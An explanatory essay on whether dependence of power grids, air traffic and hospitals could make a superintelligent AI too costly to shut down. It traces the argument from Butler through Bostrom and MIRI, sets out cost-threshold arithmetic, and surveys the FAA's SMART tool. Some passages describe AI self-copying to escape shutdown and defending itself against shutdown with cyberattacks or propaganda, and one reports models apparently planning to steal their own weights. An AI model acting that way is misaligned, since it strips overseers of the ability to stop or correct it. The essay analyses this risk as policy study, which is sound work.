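# Could a Superintelligent System Become Impossible to Turn Off Once Vital Services Depend on It?

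## What does it mean to be unable to turn an AI system off?

People often respond to warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by saying that somebody could turn a system off if it became dangerous. There have been two objections to this. The first is that the system might by then be running air traffic control, power grids and other vital services, so that stopping it would do harm nobody would accept. The second is that somebody would have to be watching, see the danger and decide to act, and most people may not be paying attention.

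The question of whether we could just unplug an AI comes up in government offices as well as in popular writing. Oliver Sourbut, in *Can't we just unplug it?*, recalls that it was one of the main questions officials asked when he visited the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities gives both sides. A colleague of its author used to say that computers would never be dangerous because you could always pull the plug out. The author replies by asking whether anyone could land all the planes safely with pencil and paper if air traffic control lost its computers, but adds that engineers can keep back-up systems, "dumber but adequate substitutes", and arrangements for taking key tools away from the central AI and working them by hand. In the author's view, that brings the risk under reasonable control, at least for old-fashioned, hard-coded software.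 The two sides disagree largely about whether it would still do so for a system far more capable than any of its substitutes.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Critical infrastructure means services whose failure quickly endangers lives or the economy, such as electricity, air traffic control, water, hospitals, payments and communications. (MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the power grid, the financial system and the internet as its cases.)

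An AI system does not have to be superintelligent for dependence to make it hard to turn off. In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, remarks that even systems with no will and no ability to plan can be hard to switch off. Greater capability probably makes the problem worse, because people would give a very capable system more work and have fewer adequate replacements for it.

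"Turning off" an AI system can mean either shutdown or withdrawal. Shutdown means stopping the system everywhere it runs, while withdrawal means removing it from a particular service that continues by other means. For example, a hospital that stops using a model to read scans and goes back to its radiologists has withdrawn the model, which still runs for everybody else. Withdrawal therefore needs a fallback, which is another way of running the service, using people, simpler software or another AI model, that can take over when the main system stops. A service is dependent on a system if it cannot keep working acceptably without it, usually because it has no good fallback. Some services also have a safe state, in which they can stop without immediate harm, as when all aircraft are on the ground.

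Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice has become too expensive or difficult to reverse. Dependence can cause it, as can contracts and political pressure. A kill switch is any prepared technical and legal means of stopping an AI system quickly.

### Three senses of "unable"

The statement that people would be unable to turn a system off can mean any of these:

1. No physical or legal means of stopping it exists.
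2. The means exists, but using it costs too much.
3. The means exists and is worth using, but nobody decides to use it.

The dependence argument concerns the second sense, and the inattention objection concerns the third. Many discussions switch between all three senses, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would count against their claims.

People who claim that there would be no means of turning an AI system off usually argue that it could be copied. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI models with self-spreading programs such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and the later WannaCry. Models are files, and once somebody shares them, other people can store copies in many places. Alan Turing's nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, went further in Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, saying that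 a system able to distribute itself around the world "has escaped in the instant that it is invented". The argument is strong for a model whose files are already public, because no developer can recall them, but weaker for a model that a company keeps to itself. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that today's most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, which have owners, addresses and power supplies. The means can also be missing in law, because engineers may be able to cut the power while no official has the authority to order it.

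Another obstacle is the harm that turning a system off would cause. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue streams. That loss is real, but a society can bear it far more easily than hospitals without electricity, and the strong form of the dependence argument is about harm to vital services. How much harm people would accept depends on the danger of leaving the system on. If everyone were certain that a system was about to kill them, they would presumably put up with a very long blackout. The argument has most force where the danger is uncertain and the harm from stopping is immediate.

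An off switch can go unused because people fail to notice a danger, explain it away, or agree that it exists but never settle who should act. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI companies that saw their models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) dismissed each incident, for instance because the AI was too incompetent to succeed. If that account is fair, the companies were watching closely and dismissed what they saw, so the example only indirectly supports the inattention objection.

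The remedies also differ. A kill switch gives people a way to turn a system off if they lack one. But a power grid controlled by that system would still need a fallback to run without it, and someone would still have to look at the warning signs.

### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Sourbut approaches the matter from the side of the system and lists six properties that make unplugging harder:

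- Rapidity: the system gains power or influence faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to see its power, or the harm it is heading for, until too late.
- Robustness: it has no single point of failure, so anyone stopping it must find and disable many parts.
- Dependence: other things of value rest on it, so removing it damages them too.
- Defence: it can answer or deter an attempt to disable it, with weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection.
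- Expansionism: it replicates, spreads or grows, which often brings the other properties with it.

Sourbut does not claim the list is complete, and thinks that enough of any one property could make a system very hard to stop. In a reply to a reader of *Un-unpluggability*, the LessWrong copy of the post, he described them as properties "which one thing has in relation to its context". The same software could be easy to unplug in one society and nearly impossible in another. Several of the properties can arise without the system scheming, because developers who compete for customers have their own reasons to make products fast, robust and hard to do without.

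Robustness and expansionism mainly threaten the means of stopping a system. Defence can do that too, or it can make people less willing to try. The argument about vital services concerns another property, dependence, which Sourbut thinks matters for two reasons. The collateral damage from unplugging the system makes doing so less attractive in itself, and it gives the people who would be harmed an incentive to resist. This is why he asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system. Sourbut also expects that emotional attachment to AI systems may produce as much resistance as economic need, a possibility that people tend to leave out when they discuss power grids.

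The inattention objection is closest to imperceptibility, but not quite the same. A system can be imperceptible because even the experts who study it do not understand how it works, whereas inattention means that few people look at it, however visible it is. Rapidity makes both problems worse because it leaves less time for anyone to notice. A system might also resist being stopped, but why it would resist is a separate question from how hard it would be to stop.

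### Where the dependence argument comes from

The argument is older than computers. Its main texts are a satirical novel, a few essays and some talks, which explain the reasoning but offer little evidence that it is right. Taylor and Dorin record that the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. Three chapters of his later novel *Erewhon* (1872), beginning with *The Book of the Machines*, present a treatise that persuaded the people of an imaginary country to destroy their machinery.

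The treatise's fictional author supposes that all machines vanish at once, along with the knowledge of how to make them and all the food they have produced, and concludes that humans "should become extinct in six weeks". His less drastic example, a sudden loss of steam power, is more relevant. He argues that society could not return to the way it lived before steam, because machines have allowed the population to grow. The effect would be as if the number of people had suddenly doubled with no additional food.

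Butler also saw that a person can have a working switch within reach and still not be free to use it. The driver of a steam engine can stop it whenever he pleases, but he "can only please to do so at certain points" that others have fixed for him, unless something unexpected blocks the line. The sentence "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches" comes from the treatise's account of people who are content with such a future. The treatise's author opposes them, although he says in his own voice that the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The Erewhonians do manage to stop their machines in the end, by destroying every invention of the previous 271 years, but the civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country.

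Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, allows that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but says that humans would still feel greatly humbled. His point concerns human pride, and he does not argue that cutting the power would do too much harm, so the talk is more relevant to the history of the off switch than to the history of dependence. In another talk that year, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said he expected machines to take control eventually and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

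Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, applied the argument to computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the central passage, quoted in *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), he wrote that once a computer is thoroughly enmeshed in a structure, "it can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He conceded that this is virtually a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that introducing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment. He also argued that post-war society could have survived without computers, and that they became essential because it adopted them uncritically.

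The writer Kevin Kelly, responding to Carr, replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage and found that it read just as well. Kelly observed that society cannot do without printing either and is better for having it, so a technology's being indispensable and irreversible is no reason by itself to worry. This seems right, but irreversibility becomes a problem when there may one day be an urgent reason to reverse the technology, which hardly anyone expects with printing.

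The bluntest version appears in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quotes a passage he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Only after reading it did he learn that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage assumes machines that do everything better than people. People let them make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for humans to make, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". This happens without anyone handing power to the machines or the machines seizing it. Kaczynski's people depend on machines because they have lost the competence to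 take over from them, whereas Butler's had grown too numerous to do without them.

By the 2010s the argument had been reduced to a rhetorical question. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom asked, "Where is the off-switch to the entire Internet?" He repeated the question in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015), and added that shutting a system off is "not necessarily so easy to do if we've grown dependent on the system". The internet is a slightly awkward example because it combines two difficulties: it has no single switch, and a world without it would suffer badly. An AI system that ran only in one company's data centres might present the second difficulty without the first.

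### The inattention objection

The inattention objection is the claim that people's failure to notice AI development, rather than their fear of it, will determine what happens. It has no well-known founding text, and it can be used against two different opponents.

One objection to relying on an off switch is that someone must recognise the danger in time and have the authority to use it, and there may be no such person. The public does not have to keep watch, because engineers can, as they do with power grids. Public inattention would leave the switch unused only if the engineers, companies and officials who could act were also inattentive, or were unwilling to accept the consequences of acting without public pressure behind them.

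The other opponent expects public fear to settle the matter, either by forcing developers to be careful or by stifling a useful technology. The reply is that most people are not frightened, because they are not thinking about AI development at all, and that the few who pay attention will make the decisions. This prediction about politics could be true even if every data centre had a well-staffed kill switch. Surveys of public concern bear on it much more directly than on the trust in switches.

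Bostrom comes close to the objection when he compares humanity to a school bus full of quibbling children, accelerating down a mountain road with no driver. But he is mostly criticizing a lack of coordination and long-term planning, and the bus would still have no driver if the passengers were paying attention. Joy comes closer when he asks why other people were not more concerned about the futures that alarmed him.

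The two replies to the off-switch argument can also apply in sequence. If nobody watches a system while it is easy to withdraw, services may come to depend on it, and people may start to watch it only when stopping it would severely disrupt those services. *The Book of the Machines* argues for acting early for this reason. Its concern is the speed at which machines were changing, rather than any machine then in use, and it wants that movement "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it".

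## How could dependence make stopping too costly?

The dependence argument is that shutting down a system would do more harm as people came to rely on it more. A system that anyone could switch off in its first week may, some years later, have become so vital that nobody dares to, even though nobody decided to give up the switch. The fullest version of this argument is MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, published in March 2025 in a series that presents its authors' own opinions, not the institute's. *Takeover Not Required* claims that an AI would not have to seize power grids, banks or the internet, because people would hand them over "willingly and enthusiastically" and then miss any chance to take them back.

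### How a service comes to depend on an AI system

Dependence starts when people adopt an AI system because it improves their work. In 2016 Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 made it possible to find a protein's shape with a few seconds of computing instead of slow laboratory work. The MIRI author uses both examples to show that people give AI systems more work because the systems do it well. If so, a system capable enough to threaten everybody would probably already be running much of the economy, since people are quickest to adopt whatever performs best. The inference is weaker if developers keep their most capable systems out of general use, or if different systems remain best at different jobs, which the author accepts is possible.

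Competition then puts cautious firms at a disadvantage. Suppose two investment firms have equally good AIs for day trading. One employs a team that questions the AI about each recommendation, studies its code and runs simulations before acting. The other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI outperforms human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The author expects checking to become harder as systems improve, because people want a superintelligence for problems too complex for them to follow.

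The example depends on the AI being reliable. If it made rare but ruinous mistakes that a reviewer could catch, the careful firm might be the only one still in business after ten years. Many vital services also face less competition than traders do, since a city seldom has two water companies competing for the same customers. But rivalry between countries can have a similar effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects AI to enter military systems within a few years because a country that refused would be dominated by its adversaries. He thinks promises to keep a human in the loop will be abandoned, as earlier promises not to connect AI to the internet were. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive and a military commander whose AI repeatedly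 gives good advice, until their only part in decisions is to click "yes, go ahead".

After a while people take the improved service for granted. In an example from MIRI, a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI later would look like killing a hundred patients a week, even though it would return the hospital to a standard that was acceptable not long ago.

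This example combines two effects. A hospital that declines the AI at the start also forgoes a hundred lives a week, so the benefit at stake is the same before and after adoption, but people judge taking something away more harshly than never providing it. The loss from removing the AI grows only if the hospital can no longer get back to saving 100 patients a week without it. Suppose that the doctors who used to work without AI have left, and that their successors would save only 40 patients a week unaided. Removing the AI would now lose 160 lives a week, 60 of them because of lock-in, the loss of the old way of working. The size of that loss in a real hospital would have to be measured.

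### Lost skills and equipment

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper engineers still cite, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people lose the ability to work the old way. An automated plant usually keeps a human operator to watch the system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process, and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault before shutting the plant down or restoring it. Bainbridge cites studies of operators changing the output level of an industrial process. Experienced operators used as few actions as possible, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to the new level. When inexperienced operators made the change, the output swung back and forth around the target.

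Physical skills deteriorate without use, so operators who rely on automation can lose the skills they will need when it breaks down. The better the automation works, the less practice they get. People who join after the plant is automated may never have learned those skills. Shutting down also takes skill, and an operator who cannot tell what has gone wrong may not know whether stopping the plant would make things better or worse.

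Equipment also tends to fall into disrepair, because keeping an unused control room in working order costs money every year and brings no benefit until somebody needs it.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, says that shutting down an AI system in the way people want largely means handing its work and control safely to humans or other AI systems. It suggests regular handover drills, which might also protect people against "human enfeeblement", but says that researchers had by then done little technical work on general methods for handovers.

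### Services built on other services

Stopping an AI becomes even more disruptive when other services rely on the ones it runs. Architects assume that their buildings will have electricity, and the MIRI author thinks that organizations are starting to design their work around AI in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a cycle in which AI-managed operations set the pace and everyone else needs more AI to keep up, until essential infrastructure and markets "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse". It compares the result to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, warns that shutting down an AI built into power, communications and finance might disrupt civilization. It also cites SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required a developer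 carrying out a full shutdown to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish two ways that several services can fail. They can share a weakness that makes them fail under the same conditions, or the failure of one can cause another to fail. Stopping a widely used model could do both. Every service that ran on the model would lose it at once, and a hospital that no longer used it might still lose its telephones because the telephone company relied on it. A fallback that looks independent may need the same network as the system it replaces.

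By this point many people have a reason to keep the system running. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues explain why humans might be unable to shut down a dangerous AI. They say a catastrophe might unfold too quickly, and AIs might be running energy grids or hold so much tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down) that replacing them would be difficult. As dependence grows, they write, shutting AIs down could become "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AIs to acquire dedicated users and even fans who would resist a shutdown, and compare this with the failure to get rid of Bitcoin or illegal websites. The scenario *AI 2027*, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, suggests how strongly such users might feel, since losing its fictional Agent-5 would be like having to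 work without a laptop and being abandoned by one's best friend.

Bitcoin is a somewhat misleading comparison. It has no owner who could stop it, so its survival is not evidence of how much harm stopping a system would cause. The point about tacit knowledge is more relevant because it would apply even to a model running in a single building.

The MIRI author also concedes that AI is making it easier to switch from one piece of software to another, because it can convert old data and rebuild old connections. This weakens part of the argument, since a service may depend heavily on having some AI without depending on any particular model. A large part of the dispute about lock-in is whether a safer model could replace a dangerous one.

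### The proposal to cut the power for Edison

*Takeover Not Required* uses electricity as its main historical example. When Thomas Edison died in October 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. According to MIRI, critics quickly objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and put lives at risk.

In his *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, President Herbert Hoover (1931) called the idea of shutting off the country's electricity in Edison's honor "a great peril to life" because fire protection, water supply, sanitation, lifts and hospitals all needed power. He said that stopping these and many other activities "even for an instant" would cause a death somewhere in the country, and that this proof of the country's dependence was itself a monument to Edison. He instead asked Americans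 to turn out their lights for one minute at ten o'clock on the night of Edison's funeral. The dependence had developed within a lifetime, as the funeral took place exactly 52 years after Edison had demonstrated his electric light, according to Fortnightly's *85 Years Ago, on October 18, The Wizard of Menlo Park Died* (2016).

The episode is good evidence that a society can come to depend on a technology so completely that even a very short interruption seems unacceptable. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in an emergency. The blackout would only have been a gesture, so even a small risk to life was enough reason to reject it. The MIRI author admits that honouring a pioneer is a weaker motive than avoiding extinction, but replies that an emergency would be harder in other ways, because people would first have to agree that the threat was real and several countries might have to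 act together.

Turning out the lights also let people stop the uses of electricity they could most easily spare, while the pumps and hospitals kept running. How disruptive a shutdown is depends heavily on how much has to stop.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let:

- p be the credence that the system is dangerous, meaning how likely the people deciding think it is;
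- H be the harm it will do if it is dangerous and keeps running;
- C be the cost of stopping it.

Stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater than the cost:

p × H > C

Dividing both sides by H gives the threshold, which is the lowest credence that justifies stopping:

p > C / H

Suppose that H is $1 trillion. If stopping costs $1 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. If dependence raises the cost to $100 billion, the threshold is 10%. Officials who think there is a 5% chance of danger should stop the system in the first case but leave it running in the second. Dependence can thus make a working off switch useless, even though the danger and the evidence are the same and everyone has acted rationally.

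The cost can be split up as well. For each service, multiply its value per day by the number of days it is interrupted and by the share of it that no fallback covers, then add up the results:

C = sum over services of (value per day × days interrupted × share not covered)

Suppose that the services running on a system are worth $5 billion a day in total and would take 20 days to restore. The cost of stopping then depends on how much of their work the fallbacks can do:

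| Share covered by fallbacks | Cost of stopping | Threshold if H is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| 90% | $10 billion | 1% |
| None | $100 billion | 10% |

In this example, the whole hundredfold increase comes from losing the fallbacks, as the services are no more valuable than before. The loss of staff, skills and old equipment therefore matters a great deal to the argument, perhaps more than the number of services that use AI. Lost skills can also lengthen the interruption, which does further damage.

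The model adds up services one by one, which understates the damage from a shutdown if the failure of one service brings down others. It also leaves out that two weeks without a service may be much more than twice as bad as one week, for example if a hospital's generators run out of fuel. Finally, the model assumes that stopping the system removes all the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may not, because people and other software may already have acted on the system's outputs. If stopping prevented only half of the harm, the thresholds in the table would double.

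### What if the harm is human extinction?

The threshold is much lower if H is the end of humanity. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, ignoring future generations, H is $80,000 trillion. A shutdown costing $100 billion would then be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were more than about one in 800,000. For a shutdown costing $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, the threshold would be about one in 800. Dependence still raises the threshold, but leaves it very low.

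The exception is a shutdown that would itself kill a large part of humanity. If it caused 80 million deaths, the threshold would be 1%, and if losing the machines would kill everyone, as in Butler's satire, there would be no point in stopping them. Warnings about the collapse of civilization may refer to something like this. But none of the warnings discussed here includes an estimate of how many people would die, and losing a service that a fallback could restore within weeks would be far less deadly than what Butler describes.

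Otherwise, a large C is not enough to explain why people would keep running a system that might kill everyone, and the argument needs at least one more claim.

One possibility is that p is very low, or that the people deciding believe it is. Estimates differ widely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence would lead to extinction. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and thought the case unsettled. An estimate in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%.

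Whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 40% hardly matters to the decision, because both are far above the threshold. But those are estimates for AI development as a whole. An official deciding whether to stop one system today needs to know how likely that system is to do the damage if it stays on until tomorrow. That probability could be extremely small, and experts could argue about it indefinitely. The MIRI author expects that there will be no clear line at which a system becomes dangerous, and that there will always be "knowledgeable, reasonable-sounding experts" willing to say that one more step is safe.

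The people who decide whether to stop a system may also bear the cost of stopping it but little of the harm from leaving it on. Suppose a company worth $50 billion would lose $10 billion by stopping its system. If the system does $1 trillion of damage, the company can lose at most $50 billion. Stopping is therefore worthwhile for the company only if the probability of that damage is above 20%, while the threshold for society is 1%. Extinction would kill the company's directors too, which gives them some reason to care, but each might consider only their own life rather than all 8 billion.

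The remaining possibility is that everybody would be better off stopping but they fail to do it together. If one company turns off its system and its customers move to a rival's equally dangerous one, the company has lost them and the danger is the same as before. Acting alone would therefore not be worthwhile at any value of p. The MIRI author gives an example from the sequels to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which the people of a hundred worlds agree to shut down their interstellar internet briefly to avert a threat. The author finds this harder to believe than faster-than-light travel. If researchers on Earth discovered that turning off the internet for three days would save everyone, the author argues, there is no authority that both left and right, or the governments of America, Europe, Russia and China, would all believe. The author therefore calls "We can just shut it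 down" a "fabricated option", something physically possible that nobody should expect to happen.

Proponents of the argument rely on these claims to different degrees:

| Source | Why people would not stop a dangerous system |
|---|---|
| MIRI | They fail to coordinate, partly because they disagree about p |
| If Anyone Builds It | Companies bear the lost revenue and explain away the warning signs |
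| Keep The Future Human | Competitors cannot afford to stop alone |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Replacement is difficult, and people with a stake in the system resist |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* | The cost itself may approach collapse |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | There is no workable alternative, or people recognize the danger too late |

The MIRI version seems the strongest of these because it holds even if stopping the system would do less harm than leaving it on. Stopping only has to be disruptive enough that some people oppose it, and the danger uncertain enough that others believe them. But this also makes the argument less about dependence. If governments had agreed when to shut a system down and had the authority to enforce that agreement, much of the MIRI author's case would no longer hold, no matter how many hospitals used the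 system. The author seems to accept this and calls for groundwork on such arrangements to begin now.

### Who are "we"?

One group may control the switch, another may lose services if the system is turned off, and a third may suffer if it is left running. The phrase "we could turn it off" obscures these differences by treating everyone affected as one person weighing harms and benefits. A company can stop its own model but has to answer to customers and shareholders. A government may have the authority to order a shutdown but lack the engineers to carry it out. Patients and passengers have neither the authority nor the engineers, but many of them can influence the government by voting.

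Even when stopping a system is worthwhile overall, the people who lose may have far more reason to fight than the people who gain. Suppose that stopping it would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people, but would cost the million people who work with it or rely on it $50 billion. The average gain is $12.50 per person, while the million lose an average of $50,000 each. They will hire lawyers and call their representatives, while hardly anyone else will do anything. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that in general, by the time the risks of a technology are clear, "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" obstruct attempts to control it.

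The people harmed by a shutdown are also easier to identify than the people it saves. If patients die after a hospital removes its AI, their families will know, but nobody can point to the people who would have died in a catastrophe that the removal prevented. The official who ordered it may appear to have caused deaths for no reason. Officials therefore have an incentive to wait for better evidence, even when waiting is dangerous.

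The million people could still be right to oppose a shutdown. The danger might be exaggerated, and some of them might die without the service. If p is uncertain, some disagreement is reasonable, though *Takeover Not Required* tends to treat it as an obstacle to the correct decision. A government that could overrule opposition instantly could also shut down useful systems by mistake.

### Collingridge's dilemma

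Stopping a technology is easiest early on, but people then know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Once the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time people could see it, whole cities depended on driving.

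Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision, which corresponds roughly to C. In the model, C starts low, when p is little more than a guess, and has risen by the time people have good evidence about p. AI might be a particularly bad case. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thinks that an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological dependence, may be one to five years away, while extinction would take 10 to 20 years. If he is right, the most convincing evidence of harm would arrive years after the last chance to act.

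As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge thought several things make a technology harder to change. Competition can narrow the options, because rivals all try to perfect the same technology and stop exploring others. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast high growth in demand to be safe and build power stations to meet it, then consumers adjust to the extra supply and the forecast comes true. Similarly, companies could install AI because they expect everyone else to, and so create a market that nobody can work in without it. Large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure also make mistakes expensive to correct. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. The data centres that run the largest AI models share at least some of them.

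Collingridge therefore advises societies to keep several options open, prefer many small units to a few large ones, choose technologies with low fixed costs when the cost of a mistake is unknown, and avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. Critics have objected that dividing a technology's development into early and late is too crude, since technology and society shape each other throughout and people can still change course during a long middle period. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to determine who counts as affected, or how to give those people real influence, so he too leaves open the question of who "we" are.

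The dilemma is also less severe than it first appears, because people can justify a precaution without knowing exactly what harm a system will do. The precaution is worthwhile if p is above C / H, and while C is small, a rough estimate may be enough. Maintaining a fallback is often the cheapest precaution because it does not require giving up the system. In the earlier example, fallbacks covering 90% of the work reduced the cost of stopping from $100 billion to $10 billion. If there were a 1% chance each year of having to stop, that $90 billion saving would be worth $900 million a year. Fallbacks would be just as useful if the system broke down by itself, so people who think superintelligence is a fantasy also have a reason to pay for them.

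### Is the outcome inevitable?

Sienicki and Sienicki make the argument more cautiously than most of its proponents. Their analysis, published in October 2026, examines step by step what would have to fail for AI to cause a permanent catastrophe. They accept that an organization with the legal authority and physical access to stop a system can still find stopping increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. But they say "the outcome is not inevitable". Independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise and tested procedures for switching over can all make an interruption less damaging. They also argue that widespread disruption is not enough to show that civilization would end, and that this claim needs a separate explanation of why people could not recover.

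They treat the ability to intervene as depending on six things: whether people can find the process causing the trouble, observe what it does, and isolate or interrupt its parts; whether somebody has effective authority to act; how far important functions depend on the system; and how much independent fallback capacity exists. They do not assign numbers to these factors or say how the factors combine. They note that spare capacity makes a dangerous model easier to stop if it is a second way of running a hospital, but harder if it is a second copy of the same model.

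This seems a better account than the claim that dependence must end in lock-in, because it identifies what would have to go wrong. But it is a conceptual analysis and provides no evidence that organizations will keep their fallbacks. The example of the two trading firms suggests why they might not. A company that pays for idle staff and spare equipment has higher costs than one that doesn't, and in most years it gets nothing in return. A regulator can remove that disadvantage by requiring every operator to keep a working fallback, though this is harder where operators compete with rivals in countries without such a rule.

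## How much AI is there in air traffic, power grids and other vital services?

In late 2026, people still controlled aircraft and the power grid in the United States, the source of most of the evidence here, and the AI tools that operators had announced mostly advised them. Plenty of other software in vital services acts by itself, but it is generally older and much simpler than the models behind chatbots. The dependence argument usually starts from a different situation, in which an AI already runs air traffic control or the grid.

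### Advising, acting under approval and acting alone

An AI can advise a person, act with a person's approval, or act alone. These differ in what happens if the person in charge does nothing. If the AI only advises, nothing happens until somebody does the work. If it needs approval, it prepares an action and waits until somebody agrees. If it acts alone, it goes ahead anyway, and a person can at most step in to stop or reverse the action.

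This scale measures how autonomous a system is, not how much people depend on it. A demand forecast only informs decisions, but a grid operator with no other forecast would struggle without it. A thermostat acts on its own but is easy to replace. Human approval can also become a formality, as it does for the chief executive in Keep The Future Human's scenario.

The kind of software matters too. Older automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as disconnecting a power line when the current is too high. Narrow machine-learning models learn one task from data, such as predicting tomorrow's demand for electricity. General-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, can write code, read reports, make plans and do many other things. Only general-purpose models lead towards superintelligence. A wind-forecasting model could become almost perfect without getting any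 better at making its own plans, so a grid that relies on narrow forecasting does not depend on anything like the system in the dependence argument.

### Air traffic

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, is replacing much of its equipment under a plan announced in May 2025 (FAA, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Plan*, 2025). Much of the plan has little to do with AI, such as a display that shows controllers what is happening on the ground at their airport, which the FAA says is working at 100 towers. But AI is a growing part of it. In April 2026, Transportation Secretary Duffy was asking Congress for $6 billion to $10 billion to bring AI into air traffic control, on top of $12.5 billion already allocated for broader upgrades, according to Quartz (2026). Duffy answered "hell no" when CBS News asked whether AI would replace controllers.

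The main AI tool in air traffic so far is SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA began using it around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). It predicts where congestion will develop, so staff can consider changing schedules and routes hours or days ahead.

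The FAA has been closing large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. Ortutay and Funk (2026) report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that SMART gives staff a clearer picture of how the weather will affect traffic over time, so they can plan around a storm and close less airspace.

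A recommendation from SMART passes through several people before it affects a flight. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists near Washington analyse the data and forward recommendations to the FAA's national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) quotes the FAA as saying that SMART cannot "take over control of an aircraft".

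SMART is probably also a narrow system. Officials have described it as predicting traffic and computing routes, which does not require a language model. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence (ASI), which built SMART, says the AI "does the math" while people make the decisions. Lawmakers have nevertheless asked whether it might hallucinate safety-critical information, a fault that people mostly associate with language models.

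The early benefits were small. When the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres (which handle aircraft between airports) on 10 November, it said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and about 80 gallons of fuel. Over seven weeks, that is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The FAA could have withdrawn SMART then and hardly any passengers would have noticed. A ground stop disrupted flights three days after the expansion, but the government and ASI both said SMART had not caused it.

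But the FAA expanded SMART nationwide only 50 days after its launch. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation. Ryan notes that the FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address their questions about testing and training. House Democrats separately asked for an audit and complained that front-line safety staff apparently had little or no say in SMART's development.

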